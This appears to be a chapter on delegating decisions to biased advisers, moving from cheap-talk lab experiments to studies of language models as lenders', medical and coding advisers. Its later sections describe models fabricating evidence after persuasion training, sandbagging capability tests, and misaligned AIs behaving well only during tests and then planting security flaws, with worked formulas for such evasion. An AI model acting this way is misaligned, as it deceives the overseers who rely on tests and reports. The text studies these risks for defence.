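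The first game provides little evidence on whether talk or delegation works better in general, because the principals could not delegate the three harmless actions and withhold the fourth. Dominguez Martinez and Sloof note that such partial delegation would have been equivalent to talk. In the second game, talk has no value in theory, so the game tests the prediction that delegating beats deciding uninformed. Neither game tests the case in Dessein's model where talk conveys some information and delegation still does better.

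Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof's own experiment lets managers withhold options. A manager has to choose one of three projects, A, B or C. The worker knows which of four states holds. In the first three states, the two want the same project. In the fourth, the manager wants A and the worker wants C, with B as a compromise. Each cell gives the manager's points first and then the worker's:

| State | Chance | Project A | Project B | Project C |
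|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | q/3 | 80, 80 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 2 | q/3 | 0, 0 | 100, 100 | 0, 0 |
| 3 | q/3 | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 100, 100 |
| 4 (conflict) | 1 − q | 120, 10 | 80, 80 | 10, 120 |

The number q is the chance that their interests agree. A manager who delegates should allow all three projects if q is above 7/10, and only A and B if q is between 12/23 (about 0.52) and 7/10. If q is below 12/23, she should allow only A, which amounts to deciding herself.

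If she listens instead, a worker in state 4 would want to report state 3 so that she picks C. It is in her interest to believe him only if q is above 33/43, or about 0.77. If q is between 12/23 and 33/43 and neither side randomises, messages can reveal only whether the state is 1. Below 12/23, they convey nothing.

The gap between 0.70 and 0.77 comes from the commitment problem. At q = 0.75, all four states are equally likely, so a claim of state 3 is true half the time. The manager would then average 55 points from choosing C and 60 from choosing A, so she chooses A. A worker who is in state 3 expects this and claims state 2 to secure the 10 points from B. The manager ends up with 67.5 points on average. Full delegation would have given her 72.5, because she could not have switched to A.

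When q is between 66/141 (about 0.47) and 33/43, there is also an equilibrium in which both players randomise. A worker in state 4 sometimes claims state 2, which gets him B for certain, and sometimes claims state 3, after which the manager picks C with probability 7/11 and A otherwise. Either claim earns him 80 points on average. Because he cannot predict her choice, he does not claim state 3 every time, and she earns more than under any form of delegation (74.1 points at q = 0.75). Delegation cannot reproduce this result because a worker who has control never faces such a gamble.

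The experiment had 466 subjects at the University of Amsterdam, in two waves that began in 2014. They played in fixed roles, with a new partner each round. After 20 rounds with talk and 20 with delegation, the managers chose between the two. The first wave used q = 0.75 and 0.6, and the second used 0.6 and 0.4. Comparisons between the highest and lowest values therefore mix the effect of q with differences between the waves, although comparisons were also made within each wave. The gains below are in points per round, relative to always choosing A. Where listening has two predictions, the higher is for the equilibrium with randomising.

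| | q = 0.75 | q = 0.6 | q = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted gain from delegating | 22.5 | 6.0 | 0 |
| Observed gain from delegating | 21.2 | 0.9 | −9.5 |
| Predicted gain from listening | 17.5 or 24.1 | 6.0 or 11.3 | 0 |
| Observed gain from listening | 23.0 | 9.6 | −3.5 |
| Managers who kept the decision | 63% | 65% | 71% |
| Workers who were open in state 4 | 2% | 7% | 12% |

Most managers kept the decision, and the share who did so rose slightly, but not significantly, as interests diverged. On average this choice was right, or at least did them no harm. Managers earned significantly more by listening than by delegating at q = 0.6, and the differences at the other two values could be due to chance. At q = 0.4 they earned less under either arrangement than they would have by ignoring the worker. Managers who had to delegate in that treatment left the worker two or three projects 58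 per cent of the time, when they should have left him only project A, and this explains most of their loss.

When managers could delegate only without restrictions, even fewer did so: 15 per cent at q = 0.6 and 6 per cent at q = 0.4. Their caution was justified, because workers with full control took C in at least three quarters of cases when they were in state 4. A taste for power does not seem to explain why managers kept the decision, whatever its role in Dessein and Holden's hierarchies, since answers to a questionnaire about control, power and authority did not predict who delegated. Managers who had earned relatively more from delegation in the earlier rounds were more likely to choose it.

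In the three states where workers' and managers' interests agreed, between 92 and 99 per cent of messages named the true state or recommended the right project. In the conflict state nearly all workers lied, and the few classed as "open" in the table include those who declined to say anything. At q = 0.75, workers claimed state 2 or recommended B in 43 per cent of conflict cases, and claimed state 3 or recommended C in 54 per cent. Managers who received either of the latter messages chose C only half the time.

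Workers need not be honest by nature to produce this pattern. After the main experiment, the same people played a simpler game in which a higher report always paid the sender more, and 34 per cent of workers told the truth every time. Yet a worker's honesty in that game hardly predicted honesty in the conflict state (correlation 0.10, not significant). Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof suggest that a few trusting managers may be enough to keep workers' messages informative. If more than one manager in ten believes whatever she hears, even a purely selfish worker does best to tell the truth whenever interests agree. *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking* (Lafky, Lai and Lim, 2022) reports a compatible finding from an experiment with teams, in which the vast majority of truthful messages in strategic settings were also the sender's best response to his beliefs about the other side.

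In the second wave at q = 0.6, workers in the conflict state were somewhat more often truthful when they could only state facts ("the state is 3") than when they could only recommend a project. Of the factual messages, 15.7 per cent were truthful, against 2.5 per cent of the recommendations. A manager who wants honest advice may therefore do slightly better by asking about the facts than by asking what to do, although most of the factual messages in the conflict state were still misleading.

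Freer conversation may help more. In Brandts and Cooper (2025), groups had to coordinate their actions and use information that only some members held. The experiment varied who made the decisions and how people could communicate. Averaged over all states, groups did better than the safe outcome only when a manager made the decisions and all three members could chat freely. Under those conditions, the informed members rarely lied.

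## How language models advise when their aims differ from the user's

People in laboratory experiments reveal more than the cheap-talk model predicts, and language models in the adviser's role reveal even more. Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested eight models on the abstract version of the loan problem, in 39,569 calls. By default, the models mostly stated the true state plus their bias instead of sending the coarse messages the theory predicts. A principal who knows the bias can subtract it to recover the true state.

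### Models with an assigned bias

Each call gave a model the true state to six decimal places, its bias and its own objective, and asked for one short message to the receiver. The bias was 0, 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 or 0.12, and each level used the same 200 random states. One basic prompt only described the game, another told the model to maximise its own payoff, and the third told it that it was an adviser and that accurate and honest communication was important.

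Four of the eight models, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3, were reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. The other four were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B. Hasani Balyani and colleagues left Llama out of the averages because 16.4 per cent of its messages broke the required format.

With no bias, every model reported the state exactly. With a bias of 0.01, 99.5 per cent of reports fell within 0.002 of the state plus the bias. The prompt's wording made almost no difference, and even models told that honesty was important added their bias. It is unclear whether this counts as lying, because the messages were usually just numbers. A model with a bias of 0.12 that sends "0.52" when the state is 0.40 may be misreporting the state or recommending the action that best serves its aim.

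Hasani Balyani and colleagues fitted a statistical rule that predicts the state from the message, and treated its predictions as the receiver's actions. No person or second model read the messages. The table shows how much of the uncertainty about the state the messages removed, and how much the principal loses in each case. The last column is calculated from the adviser's median loss, which exceeds a well-calibrated principal's loss by b².

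| Bias b | Information revealed, best equilibrium | Information revealed, models | Loss from listening, best equilibrium | Loss from delegating | Loss from listening to the models, bias corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 53% | 96% | 0.0033 | 0.0001 | below 0.0001 |
| 0.04 | 33% | 91% | 0.0132 | 0.0016 | below 0.0001 |
| 0.08 | 22% | 85% | 0.0263 | 0.0064 | 0.0011 |
| 0.12 | 18% | 82% | 0.0352 | 0.0144 | 0.0019 |

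The models revealed between 1.8 and 4.5 times as much information as the best equilibrium allows. They revealed less as the bias grew, as the theory predicts, but the decline was far smaller than predicted.

The reasoning models could produce the strategic messages when they had a hint. In a further set of calls, the prompt said that the equilibrium divides the states into intervals and how many there are. Gemini 3.5 Flash then named a correct interval in 84 to 99 per cent of its messages, depending on the bias, and GPT-5.5 did so in 65 to 80 per cent. The other two reasoning models did so in 20 to 64 per cent, and the four older models almost never did.

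Hasani Balyani and colleagues nearly missed this result. Their original program took the first number in each message, so it read "Interval 7" as 7 and a range starting at 0.51 as 0.51. At b = 0.01, it scored GPT-5.5 as sending only two kinds of message, although GPT-5.5 had named one of the seven correct intervals in four out of five messages. They caught the error by counting the intervals stated in the text.

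It is less clear that the models worked out the intervals, because the formula is standard and very probably in their training data. When the prompt gave an interval count that no equilibrium can have, Gemini 3.5 Flash ignored it and named an interval from the true equilibrium in 9 to 35 per cent of messages. No other model did this in more than 2 per cent.

The models also had no reason to be vague. The statistical rule adapted to whatever they sent, so a model that revealed everything lost b², while one that sent intervals lost b² plus the receiver's own loss. At b = 0.01, these losses are 0.0001 and 0.0034. The hint raised the models' losses in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias. Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment therefore can't show what these models would do if vagueness reduced their losses.

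### Correcting for a known bias

Suppose the lending tool behaves like these models and its bias is 0.1. For a company that deserves $500,000, the memo recommends $600,000. A manager who knows the bias subtracts $100,000 and lends the right amount. She does this for every company, so her loss is zero, compared with 0.01 if she delegates and 0.0308 if she relied on advice from a strategic tool. This reverses Dessein's ranking, so she should keep the decision.

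A manager who takes the figure at face value lends $600,000. She chooses ω + b in every state, so her loss is b², the same as if she had delegated. Her right to set the loan doesn't change what the bank lends.

The manager can benefit from correcting the tool's figures without knowing its bias, b, precisely. If she subtracts d from every figure, her loss is (b − d)², which is smaller than the b² she would lose by delegating for any d between zero and 2b. With a bias of 0.1, her loss from delegating is 0.01. Subtracting 0.15 reduces it to 0.0025, but subtracting 0.25 raises it to 0.0225.

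These calculations hold only if the tool keeps the same rule after the manager starts to subtract. The experiment did not test this, because the models sent each message with no memory of earlier ones and got no information about what the receiver did. Adding b is the right choice for an adviser that expects to be believed, so the models took only the first step of the inflation spiral. They had no reason to add more to offset a receiver's subtraction. The prompt also stated the bias and gave the state as a single number. A real lending tool has to infer the right loan from a large file, and its bias comes from training and may never have been measured.

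### Advisers that learn from the response

Training an adviser on how the receiver reacts brings its behaviour closer to the theory. Condorelli and Furlan (2023), in *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, simulated two simple learning programs playing the cheap-talk game against each other, typically for several hundred thousand rounds. The sender kept a running estimate of the payoff from each message in each state, and the receiver did the same for each action after each message. Both mostly chose the option with the highest estimate, and experimented less over time.

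The game had six states, and Condorelli and Furlan ran it 1,000 times at each of 101 biases between 0 and 0.5. Most runs ended at or very near an equilibrium, and the messages became less informative as the bias grew. For biases between 0.1 and 0.3, the programs reached either the most informative equilibrium or the second most informative. Above 0.3, where babbling is the only equilibrium in this version of the game, the messages conveyed almost no information. The pattern was the same with three or nine states and with other loss functions.

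The outcome changes when the receiver adapts faster than the sender. In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) model a sender that learns by trial and error and a receiver that always knows the sender's current rule and responds optimally. They prove that once the bias exceeds a very small level, the sender never settles on any equilibrium. In their simulations, with biases of 0.1 and 0.2, the sender used one or a few messages for the strongest states and kept changing its messages for the rest.

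In each state below the top group, the sender learns to send the message for a slightly stronger state. The sender then stops using the weakest state's message except in random experiments, so the receiver learns to treat it as uninformative and responds with a middling action. The sender then starts using that message for middling states, and the cycle repeats. At any given moment, the messages reveal the states below the top group almost exactly. Both sides did better on average than in the best equilibrium.

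That result requires a receiver who keeps up with the sender. A credit manager would have to know how the tool is using its figures this month, because last month's correction could now be wrong. Calvano and colleagues conjecture that a receiver who lagged behind the sender would learn less, and that communication might even collapse into babbling. The manager may lag in this way if the vendor keeps retraining the tool on the loans that managers approve.

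Language models that learn from a listener's reactions have more ways to mislead than these programs, which have no language, only a table of numbers. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained two small models to act as prosecutors in cases from the Old Bailey, London's historic criminal court. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence. A larger model played the juror and reported its probability of convicting after each of three rounds. The prosecutors were rewarded almost entirely for raising that probability.

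With a juror who started at 10 per cent, the trained prosecutors raised the probability to about 96 per cent on average, up from 59 and 47 per cent before training. The number of fabricated claims rose from about one per case to more than six. The habit carried over to tasks outside the training, such as persuading a buyer to view a house. (*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) also found that reinforcement learning made a small model more persuasive, including to models it had not trained against.)

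A juror can't correct for invented evidence by subtracting a constant. The prosecutor also differs from the lending tool in aiming for a conviction whatever the facts, like the job applicant who always wants the highest wage. A juror who understood this would give no weight to a claim she couldn't check.

Not all of the fabrications were deliberate. As training went on, the models became worse at spotting their own invented claims when Wei and colleagues asked whether the claims were true, even though the inventions became more obvious. Asking such an adviser whether it is sure would therefore be a poor safeguard. The best results came from combining guidance on acceptable strategies, a few clean examples and a penalty for misleading ones. Training the models to detect fabrications did not reliably help.

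### Biases that nobody assigned

In two recent studies, the models were biased although the researchers had neither prompted nor trained them to be. In *Loyalty Capture*, So and Imas (2026) asked eight models how much a fictional company should spend on projects such as a research programme. The chief executive would receive a $250,000 bonus if operating income reached $9.8 million, and cutting the project would raise this year's income. The instructions told the models to be objective and to consider long-term value. So and Imas varied only the two sentences that stated whether the model reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor.

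When income was about to fall $30,000 short of the target, models reporting to the chief executive recommended cutting 8.1 percentage points more of the budget than when the target was safe. For models reporting to the auditor, the increase was 4.3 points. The 3.8-point difference is only weakly significant (one-sided p = 0.065), though the evidence is stronger when the chief executive is compared with the board and auditor together. A follow-up with four models kept the chief executive as the supervisor and changed who would get the bonus. The recommended cut rose by 12.2 points when the chief executive would get it and by 4.2 points when another executive would.

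Three of the eight models showed no significant shift towards the chief executive's bonus. So and Imas also chose the models after pilot tests to ensure that some would be responsive, which makes the average weak evidence about AI models in general. But the bias would be hard for a board to correct, because the extra cuts appeared when the bonus was at risk, and the models showed no such shift for an equipment purchase that did not affect operating income. A board that had measured the bias in a quarter when the target was safe would correct too little in a quarter when it was not.

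Priyanshu and colleagues found that the user's wealth biased the flights that models recommended. Compared with recommendations made without personal information, the recommended flights were on average $85 more expensive for rich users and $51 cheaper for poor users. When users asked for the cheapest flight, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to rich users and $128 to poor ones. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the gap was only about $20. The models rarely mentioned that a cheaper option existed.

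A traveller can't subtract this bias from the advice, because she receives a list of flights rather than a number and never sees what the model would have recommended to someone poorer. Whether hiding information from the model reduced the bias depended on which information was hidden. Blocking financial details nearly eliminated the gap in flight prices between richer and poorer users, but blocking employment details increased GPT-5.5's gap for health insurance by 40 per cent. When Claude Opus 4.8 could open only two emails, the gap was $248, compared with $59 when it could read the whole inbox, perhaps because a model that can open only a few emails goes straight to the financial ones.

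A price limit in dollars worked better than a request for the cheapest option. It brought the gap close to zero for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The traveller can set such a limit without knowing how the model is biased.

### When the wording changes the decision

In the cheap-talk model, a message matters only for what it reveals about the state. Real advice also has a style, and people may respond to it. Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* with 162 people who reported medical training or clinical experience. Participants answered questions from the United States medical licensing exam, read an AI analysis and could then change their answers.

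The AI analyses raised overall accuracy from 45.7 to 57.5 per cent, but people switched from a right answer to a wrong one in an average of 2.81 per cent of cases. The rate ranged from zero with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 6.6 per cent with a small open model. In 19 cases, people made this switch even though the AI's own answer was correct. One participant had rightly judged that a patient's earwax needed no treatment because the patient could hear well, but changed the answer after reading in the analysis that he might have undiagnosed hearing loss.

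This part of the study can't separate the effect of wording from that of content, because the analyses also made different claims, some of them wrong. Some people might have changed their minds on a second look anyway. To hold the information fixed, Cheng and colleagues had each model write from the same pool of medical claims. They then gave the texts to two simulated readers, one prompted to reason by Bayes' rule and the other to show common human biases.

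With text from Llama-3.1-8B, the Bayesian reader got 80.1 per cent of the questions right and the biased reader 74.0 per cent. With text from GPT-5.1, the figures were 92.3 and 91.9 per cent, and none of the five larger models produced a gap between the two readers of more than 0.6 points in either direction. The control was also imperfect, because the Bayesian reader's accuracy varied from 75 to 94 per cent depending on which model wrote the text. The smaller models had therefore probably dropped or garbled some claims as well as phrasing them badly.

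## Limiting an adviser whose aims are uncertain

A manager who can't correct a tool's recommendations can still limit what the tool may do. For example, the bank could let the tool set loan amounts but block any loan above $700,000. This is restricted delegation, in which the adviser decides but may choose only from a permitted set of actions. Bengt Holmström showed in 1984 that a principal who can commit to a rule, but cannot pay the agent for good decisions, does best with restricted delegation.

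### A cap on a known bias

Suppose the tool's bias is 0.3, which is large enough to make full delegation a mistake. The bank would lose 0.09 by delegating and 0.083 by lending half every time. With a cap c, the tool lends its target, ω + b, whenever this is below c, and otherwise lends c. The cap therefore binds for every state above c − b. All of those companies get the same loan, so the best cap equals the average amount they deserve, which is halfway between c − b and 1:

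c = (c − b + 1)/2, which gives c = 1 − b.

At b = 0.3 the cap is $700,000. It binds for companies that deserve more than $400,000, and these deserve $700,000 on average.

The bank's loss has two parts. In states below 1 − 2b, the tool overshoots by b, which contributes b²(1 − 2b). In the remaining states, which have probability 2b, the error runs evenly from b too much to b too little. The average squared error there is b²/3, which contributes 2b³/3. The total is

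b² − 4b³/3.

For b = 0.3 this is 0.054, which corresponds to a typical error of about $232,000. The strongest companies get less than they deserve, with one that deserves the full million getting $700,000.

| Bias b | Best cap | Loss from listening | Loss from full delegation | Loss from delegating with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $900,000 | 0.0308 | 0.0100 | 0.0087 |
| 0.2 | $800,000 | 0.0608 | 0.0400 | 0.0293 |
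| 0.3 | $700,000 | 0.0833 | 0.0900 | 0.0540 |
| 0.4 | $600,000 | 0.0833 | 0.1600 | 0.0747 |
| 0.5 | $500,000 | 0.0833 | 0.2500 | 0.0833 |

The cap makes little difference when the bias is small. At b = 1/2 it always binds, so the tool no longer decides anything. For every bias below 1/2, delegating with a cap also beats talk through the best possible mediator. The mediator's loss is b(1 − b)/3, which is b(1 − 2b)²/3 higher than the loss with a cap. A mediator could beat full delegation at biases above 1/4, but it has no advantage once the bank can set a cap.

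Melumad and Shibano proved in 1991 that no other permitted set does better in this model. Their optimal set runs from b to 1 − b, but the lower limit has no effect because the tool would never choose to lend less than b. Much cruder limits work almost as well. Kolotilin and colleagues report that Alonso and Matouschek (2008) showed that if delegation can help the principal, a choice between just two actions can help her. At b = 0.3, letting the tool choose either $340,000 or $660,000 gives a loss of 0.058, close to the 0.054 from the best cap.

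As with full delegation, the manager has to promise not to change the tool's loans. The exception is the maximum, because $700,000 is already her own best guess for the companies that get it. If the bank can commit only to ruling out some amounts, Kolotilin and colleagues find that her loss for small biases is about 4b²/3, compared with roughly b² under full commitment. The permitted amounts then have to be about 2b apart to keep her from changing the tool's choices, so she learns less about each company.

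That drawback may be worth accepting, because a bank can often enforce a limit on amounts through technology. Kolotilin and colleagues mention financial companies whose software blocks trades in certain products at certain prices. A promise not to overrule the tool is much harder to build into software.

### When the bias is unknown

The bank has to know b to set the right cap. Suppose the tool normally favours loans that are $50,000 too large, but there is an 8 per cent chance that its training went badly wrong and it favours loans that are $1 million too large. The expected loss from full delegation is 0.92 × 0.0025 + 0.08 × 1, or 0.0823. Lending $500,000 every time gives an expected loss of 0.0833, so a small chance of a severe conflict removes almost all the benefit of delegating to a tool that is usually excellent.

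The average bias is only 0.126. If the bank knew the bias was exactly 0.126, it would lose 0.016 by delegating. With squared losses, the expected loss from delegating is the square of the average bias plus the variance of the bias, and here the variance accounts for four fifths of the total.

Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, study the same two quantities in a model with these payoffs. They call the designer's average belief about the bias "mean-alignment" and the spread of her beliefs "interpretability". They find that the two are complements in value, so reducing a system's average bias is worth more when the designer is surer what the bias is. One likely reason is that a designer who is very unsure will restrict the system tightly anyway, so she gains less from a lower average bias.

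The figure of 0.0823 also assumes that a tool with a bias of $1 million can lend a company up to twice what it asked for. If the bank blocks loans larger than the request, its expected loss falls to 0.029. The best cap is about $775,000, which reduces the loss to 0.018, a typical error of $134,000. If the bank knew that the bias was $50,000, the best cap would be $950,000, and it would hardly reduce the loss. A cap therefore helps far more when the bank is unsure of the bias. But it only protects the bank against loans that are too large. If the tool might instead lend good companies too little, the bank would need a minimum as well.

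These calculations also assume that the bank knows how often each kind of company applies, which a bank entering a new market may not know. In *Delegation without Priors*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) study a principal who knows the agent's bias and the range of possible states, but does not know how likely each state is. She judges every rule by its loss in the worst state.

A fixed cap doesn't help her. If the permitted set includes any amount that the tool would target in some state, the tool will choose that amount in that state and overshoot by b. He and colleagues show that with a fixed permitted set her worst-case loss can't be lower than b² or 1/4, whichever is smaller. She can limit it to b² by delegating fully, or to 1/4 by always lending half.

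She can do better by choosing the permitted set at random. In an example from He and colleagues, b = 1/2 and the best fixed rule has a worst-case loss of 0.25. The random rule gives every company $250,000 with probability 1/3, and lets the tool choose any amount from $500,000 to $1 million with probability 2/3. For a company that deserves nothing, the squared errors under these two options are 0.0625 and 0.25. For one that deserves the full million, they are 0.5625 and zero. The average loss is 0.1875 for both companies, and no higher for any company in between. Randomizing helps because the two options do badly for different companies.

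The best random rule always allows a default amount,

a₀ = b(1 − ½e^(1 − 1/b)),

and never allows the amounts just above it, up to 2b − a₀. Sometimes it also lets the tool choose from a higher range, whose lower and upper ends are random. At b = 1/2 the default is $408,000, and the tool can never lend between that and $592,000. For a company that deserves nothing, the tool's target is $500,000, which is equally far from both amounts, so it accepts the default. If the bank allowed the amounts in between, the tool would simply lend $500,000. For a stronger company the target is higher, and at some point the tool prefers to jump the gap. The worst-case loss is a₀², or 0.166. At smaller biases the rule gains less. At b = 0.3, for instance, it reduces the worst-case loss only from 0.09 to 0.081.

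The bank could run this rule in two steps. It would first draw the lower end of the higher range at random and announce it. The tool would then either take the default or apply for more, and its application would succeed with a fixed probability. He and colleagues compare this with companies whose investment projects must clear a hurdle before managers get a much larger budget.

They also prove that the rule remains optimal if the principal knows only an upper limit on the bias and uses that limit as b, even if the bias differs from state to state. But the bank would have to use a limit close to 1 to cover the 8 per cent chance of a tool that went badly wrong. The default is then almost $500,000 and the worst-case loss almost 0.25, so the bank gains almost nothing compared with always lending half. The cap of $775,000 keeps much more of the tool's value, but it relies on the 8 per cent figure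 being roughly right.

### An adviser that may be hostile

The lending tool favors lending more to stronger companies, however biased it is. Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, instead consider an AI whose aims may be the opposite of its user's. In their model, a designer chooses which facts about patients to show the AI before it reports who needs a treatment. The AI is either aligned and reports the truth, or hostile and tries to do as much harm as possible without being caught.

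In the leading example, a risky treatment works for 40 per cent of patients. The designer scores 1 for treating a patient who needs it, −1 for treating one who doesn't, and zero for leaving a patient untreated. With no further information, she treats nobody. She then gives the AI an attribute that splits the patients into groups of 40 and 60 per cent, and asks it how common the need for treatment is in each group. She doesn't know how the attribute relates to need, so she can only check that the answers are consistent with the overall figure of 40 per cent.

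In the best case, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment, and an aligned AI reports this. The designer treats them and scores 0.4 per patient in the population. In the worst case, the attribute is just as informative, but a hostile AI reports that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and that two thirds of the larger group do. Two thirds of 60 per cent is 40 per cent, so the report passes her check. She treats everyone in the larger group, though none of them need it, and scores −0.6. A bank could miss the same kind of deception if it only checked whether its tool approved the usual share of applicants.

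She can reduce the danger by giving the AI an attribute that picks out slightly less than 20 per cent of patients. To get her to treat the larger group, a hostile AI would have to report that at least half of it needed treatment. That group contains more than 80 per cent of patients, so the report would imply that more than 40 per cent of all patients needed treatment, which she would know was false. The AI can therefore influence only her decision about the smaller group.

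| Attribute shown to the AI | Best case | Worst case | Best choice if the chance of a hostile AI is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks out 40% of patients | 0.4 | −0.6 | below 1/3 |
| Picks out just under 20% | about 0.2 | about −0.2 | between 1/3 and 1/2 |
| None | 0 | 0 | above 1/2 |

This is why Fudenberg and Liang recommend attributes that isolate rare groups. The designer can't ensure the AI uses an attribute properly, but she can limit how many patients its report affects. If 25 per cent of patients need treatment and the attribute separates 1 per cent of them from the rest, even a hostile AI can cause at most 1 per cent of patients to be wrongly treated.

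When less than a third of patients need treatment, the designer can give the AI a fully informative attribute without risking that it will get her to treat the larger group. Each additional patient the AI could help is then also one it could harm. If she weighs the possibilities that the AI is aligned or hostile by their probability, she should give it this attribute when it is more likely aligned, and otherwise give it nothing. She would choose a rarer group only if she also limited the harm she would accept, for example to wrongly treating no more than 10 per cent of patients.

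The designer has more options if she knows something about how informative an attribute can be. For example, some patterns of irregular heartbeat might prove that a patient needs treatment, but none could prove that a patient doesn't need it. A hostile AI then can't direct her to patients who certainly don't need treatment. If 30 per cent of patients need treatment, Fudenberg and Liang's formula implies that a suitable attribute of this kind is worth using until the chance that the AI is hostile reaches about 71 per cent, so she can benefit slightly even from an adviser that is probably hostile.

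In this model's severe worst case, the hostile AI knows everything, has aims exactly opposed to the designer's, and encounters an attribute that is as useful as possible for deceiving her. The designer also acts on the AI's report as if it were true, however suspicious she is. Fudenberg and Liang leave partly aligned systems, such as the lending tool, to later work.

### One decision or every decision

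An adviser may be aligned well enough for one decision but not for another. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) first ask when a principal would be willing to delegate every possible decision to an agent. Even if the two share values, the principal must trust the agent's beliefs completely, which means that whenever she learns that the agent expects some quantity to be at least t, she must expect so too. This result comes from Dorst and colleagues (2021).

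They then let the agent's values differ from the principal's and prove that universal delegation requires near-perfect alignment. If the principal would prefer one act to another after learning exactly what the agent believes and wants, the agent must prefer it too. Otherwise someone could construct a decision in which the disagreement hurts her.

For example, the bank does well to delegate ordinary loans to the lending tool with a bias of $100,000. But suppose the only options are $500,000 and $650,000, and the bank already knows that the company deserves between $480,000 and $570,000. The smaller loan is always closer to what the company deserves, but the tool always picks the larger one because it is closer to the tool's target. The bank would do better to lend $500,000 without asking. Reducing the bias makes such cases rarer, but some remain as long as there is any bias.

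The principal can delegate a limited set of decisions to an agent she disagrees with. Herrmann and colleagues describe a bet that pays $1 if it rains. The principal thinks the chance of rain is 50 per cent and doesn't yet know what the bet will cost. The agent will put the chance at either 60 or 40 per cent. She believes it is badly underconfident, so that it always rains when the agent's estimate is 60 per cent and never when it is 40. If the bet costs between 40 and 60 cents, she therefore expects the agent to buy it only when it is going to rain. At any other price, the agent does what she would have done without its information. So she can't lose by delegating, even though she would disagree with the agent about some bets. At a price of 90 cents, for example, she would want to buy if she knew the agent's estimate was 60 per cent, but the agent would refuse.

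In this example, the principal and the agent disagree about probabilities, not values, and the comparison is between delegating and deciding without the agent's information. If the principal could hear the forecast and place the bet herself, she would do better than by delegating. The lending tool is a clearer case of delegating despite different values.

Herrmann and colleagues add that a capable agent can change which decisions arise, an ability they call its reach. A lending tool might handle applications the manager would never have had time to consider. This could make it worth using despite its bias. But an AI with more options can also get into situations the principal would have avoided, such as high-stakes automated negotiations. The principal has to compare the decisions she and the agent would each face, and how well each would decide.

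### Tests the adviser cannot recognise

If the bank doesn't know a tool's aims, it can test the tool before deciding how much freedom to give it. Bergemann and colleagues analyze tests of ability, assuming that a tool can hide an ability but can't fake one. Suppose more capable tools are also less biased, so the bank wants to give them more freedom. A capable tool then gains by showing what it can do, and a weaker one can't imitate it. In their model, the bank does as well as if it had known each tool's ability and bias from the start.

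If more capable tools are more biased, the tests are useless. The bank would like to restrict the capable tools more tightly, but they can fail the tests on purpose, which is known as sandbagging, and get the looser limits meant for weaker tools. The bank's best option is to give every tool the same permitted set, whatever the test results.

Tests of behaviour have a similar problem, since a misaligned system can behave well until the tests are over. Volkswagen's diesel cars, for example, had software that detected emissions tests and temporarily reduced emissions. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) studies what a principal can achieve if the AI can't tell a test from the real task and remembers nothing of earlier tests. Such forgetting is more plausible for software than for people, because a developer can run many identical copies or reset the system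 after each test. Developers may also want a system to forget for other reasons. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) describes a medical AI that looks for blood donors and deletes what it learned about unsuitable patients.

In the model, the AI tool either behaves well or misbehaves each time it acts. If the bank uses the tool, the bank gains G when the tool behaves well and loses 1 when it misbehaves. In real use, a misaligned tool gains R by misbehaving and loses 1 by behaving well. If the bank rejects the tool, both get zero. The bank runs N tests and accepts the tool only if it behaves well in all of them.

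Because the tool can't distinguish one occasion from another, it has to behave well with the same probability g each time. It passes with probability g^N, and being accepted is then worth R(1 − g) − g to it. If it always behaved well, it would be accepted and gain nothing it wanted. If it never did, it would always be rejected. Its best choice is

g = N/(N + 1) × R/(R + 1).

A tool with R = 9 has a lot to gain from being accepted. With 10 tests, it behaves well 82 per cent of the time and has a 13 per cent chance of passing them all. With 100 tests, it behaves well 89 per cent of the time, but its chance of passing them all falls to about 1 in 100,000. More tests make the tool behave well more often, but they also give the bank many more chances to catch it misbehaving.

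The bank may even profit from a tool it knows is misaligned. Suppose G = 1 and R = 9, and the bank accepts any tool that behaves well in slightly less than 90 per cent of a very large number of tests. A misaligned tool will then behave well about 90 per cent of the time, including in real use, and the bank earns about 0.8 per task from it. This works only if the bank commits to its rule in advance. Otherwise, if misaligned tools were worth having, the bank would accept every tool regardless of results, and the tools would have no reason to behave well. Chen and colleagues show that without commitment the bank can't do better than by accepting only aligned tools.

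Commitment matters even more if the tool remembers its tests. If the bank commits to choosing the number of tests at random, the tool stays unsure whether a task is a test, and the bank can do as well as before. Without commitment, the tests are worthless, because the tool misbehaves after the last possible test, when it can be sure that any task is real. The bank therefore learns nothing useful from good behaviour in the tests.

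*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) applies the model to an AI coding assistant. A company runs 1,000 tests and will then use the assistant 10,000 times. The company initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the assistant is misaligned and wants to put security flaws into its code. If a misaligned assistant did this at a fixed rate of 1 per cent, the tests would almost certainly expose it. The odds that an assistant was misaligned after passing every test would be less than 1 in 20,000.

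A strategic assistant that can't recognise the tests would misbehave much less often, about once in 1,000 tasks. It would have a 37 per cent chance of passing every test. If it passed, it would introduce about 10 flaws in real use. Passing the tests would reduce the company's estimate of the chance that the assistant is misaligned only from 50 to about 27 per cent.

More tests would not reduce the 37 per cent but would reduce the number of flaws. With 10,000 tests, the assistant would still pass 37 per cent of the time, but it would introduce only about one flaw in 10,000 uses. This differs from the result for the lending tool because Kovařík and colleagues assume that the assistant loses nothing by behaving well in real use, so it can be as careful as the tests require.

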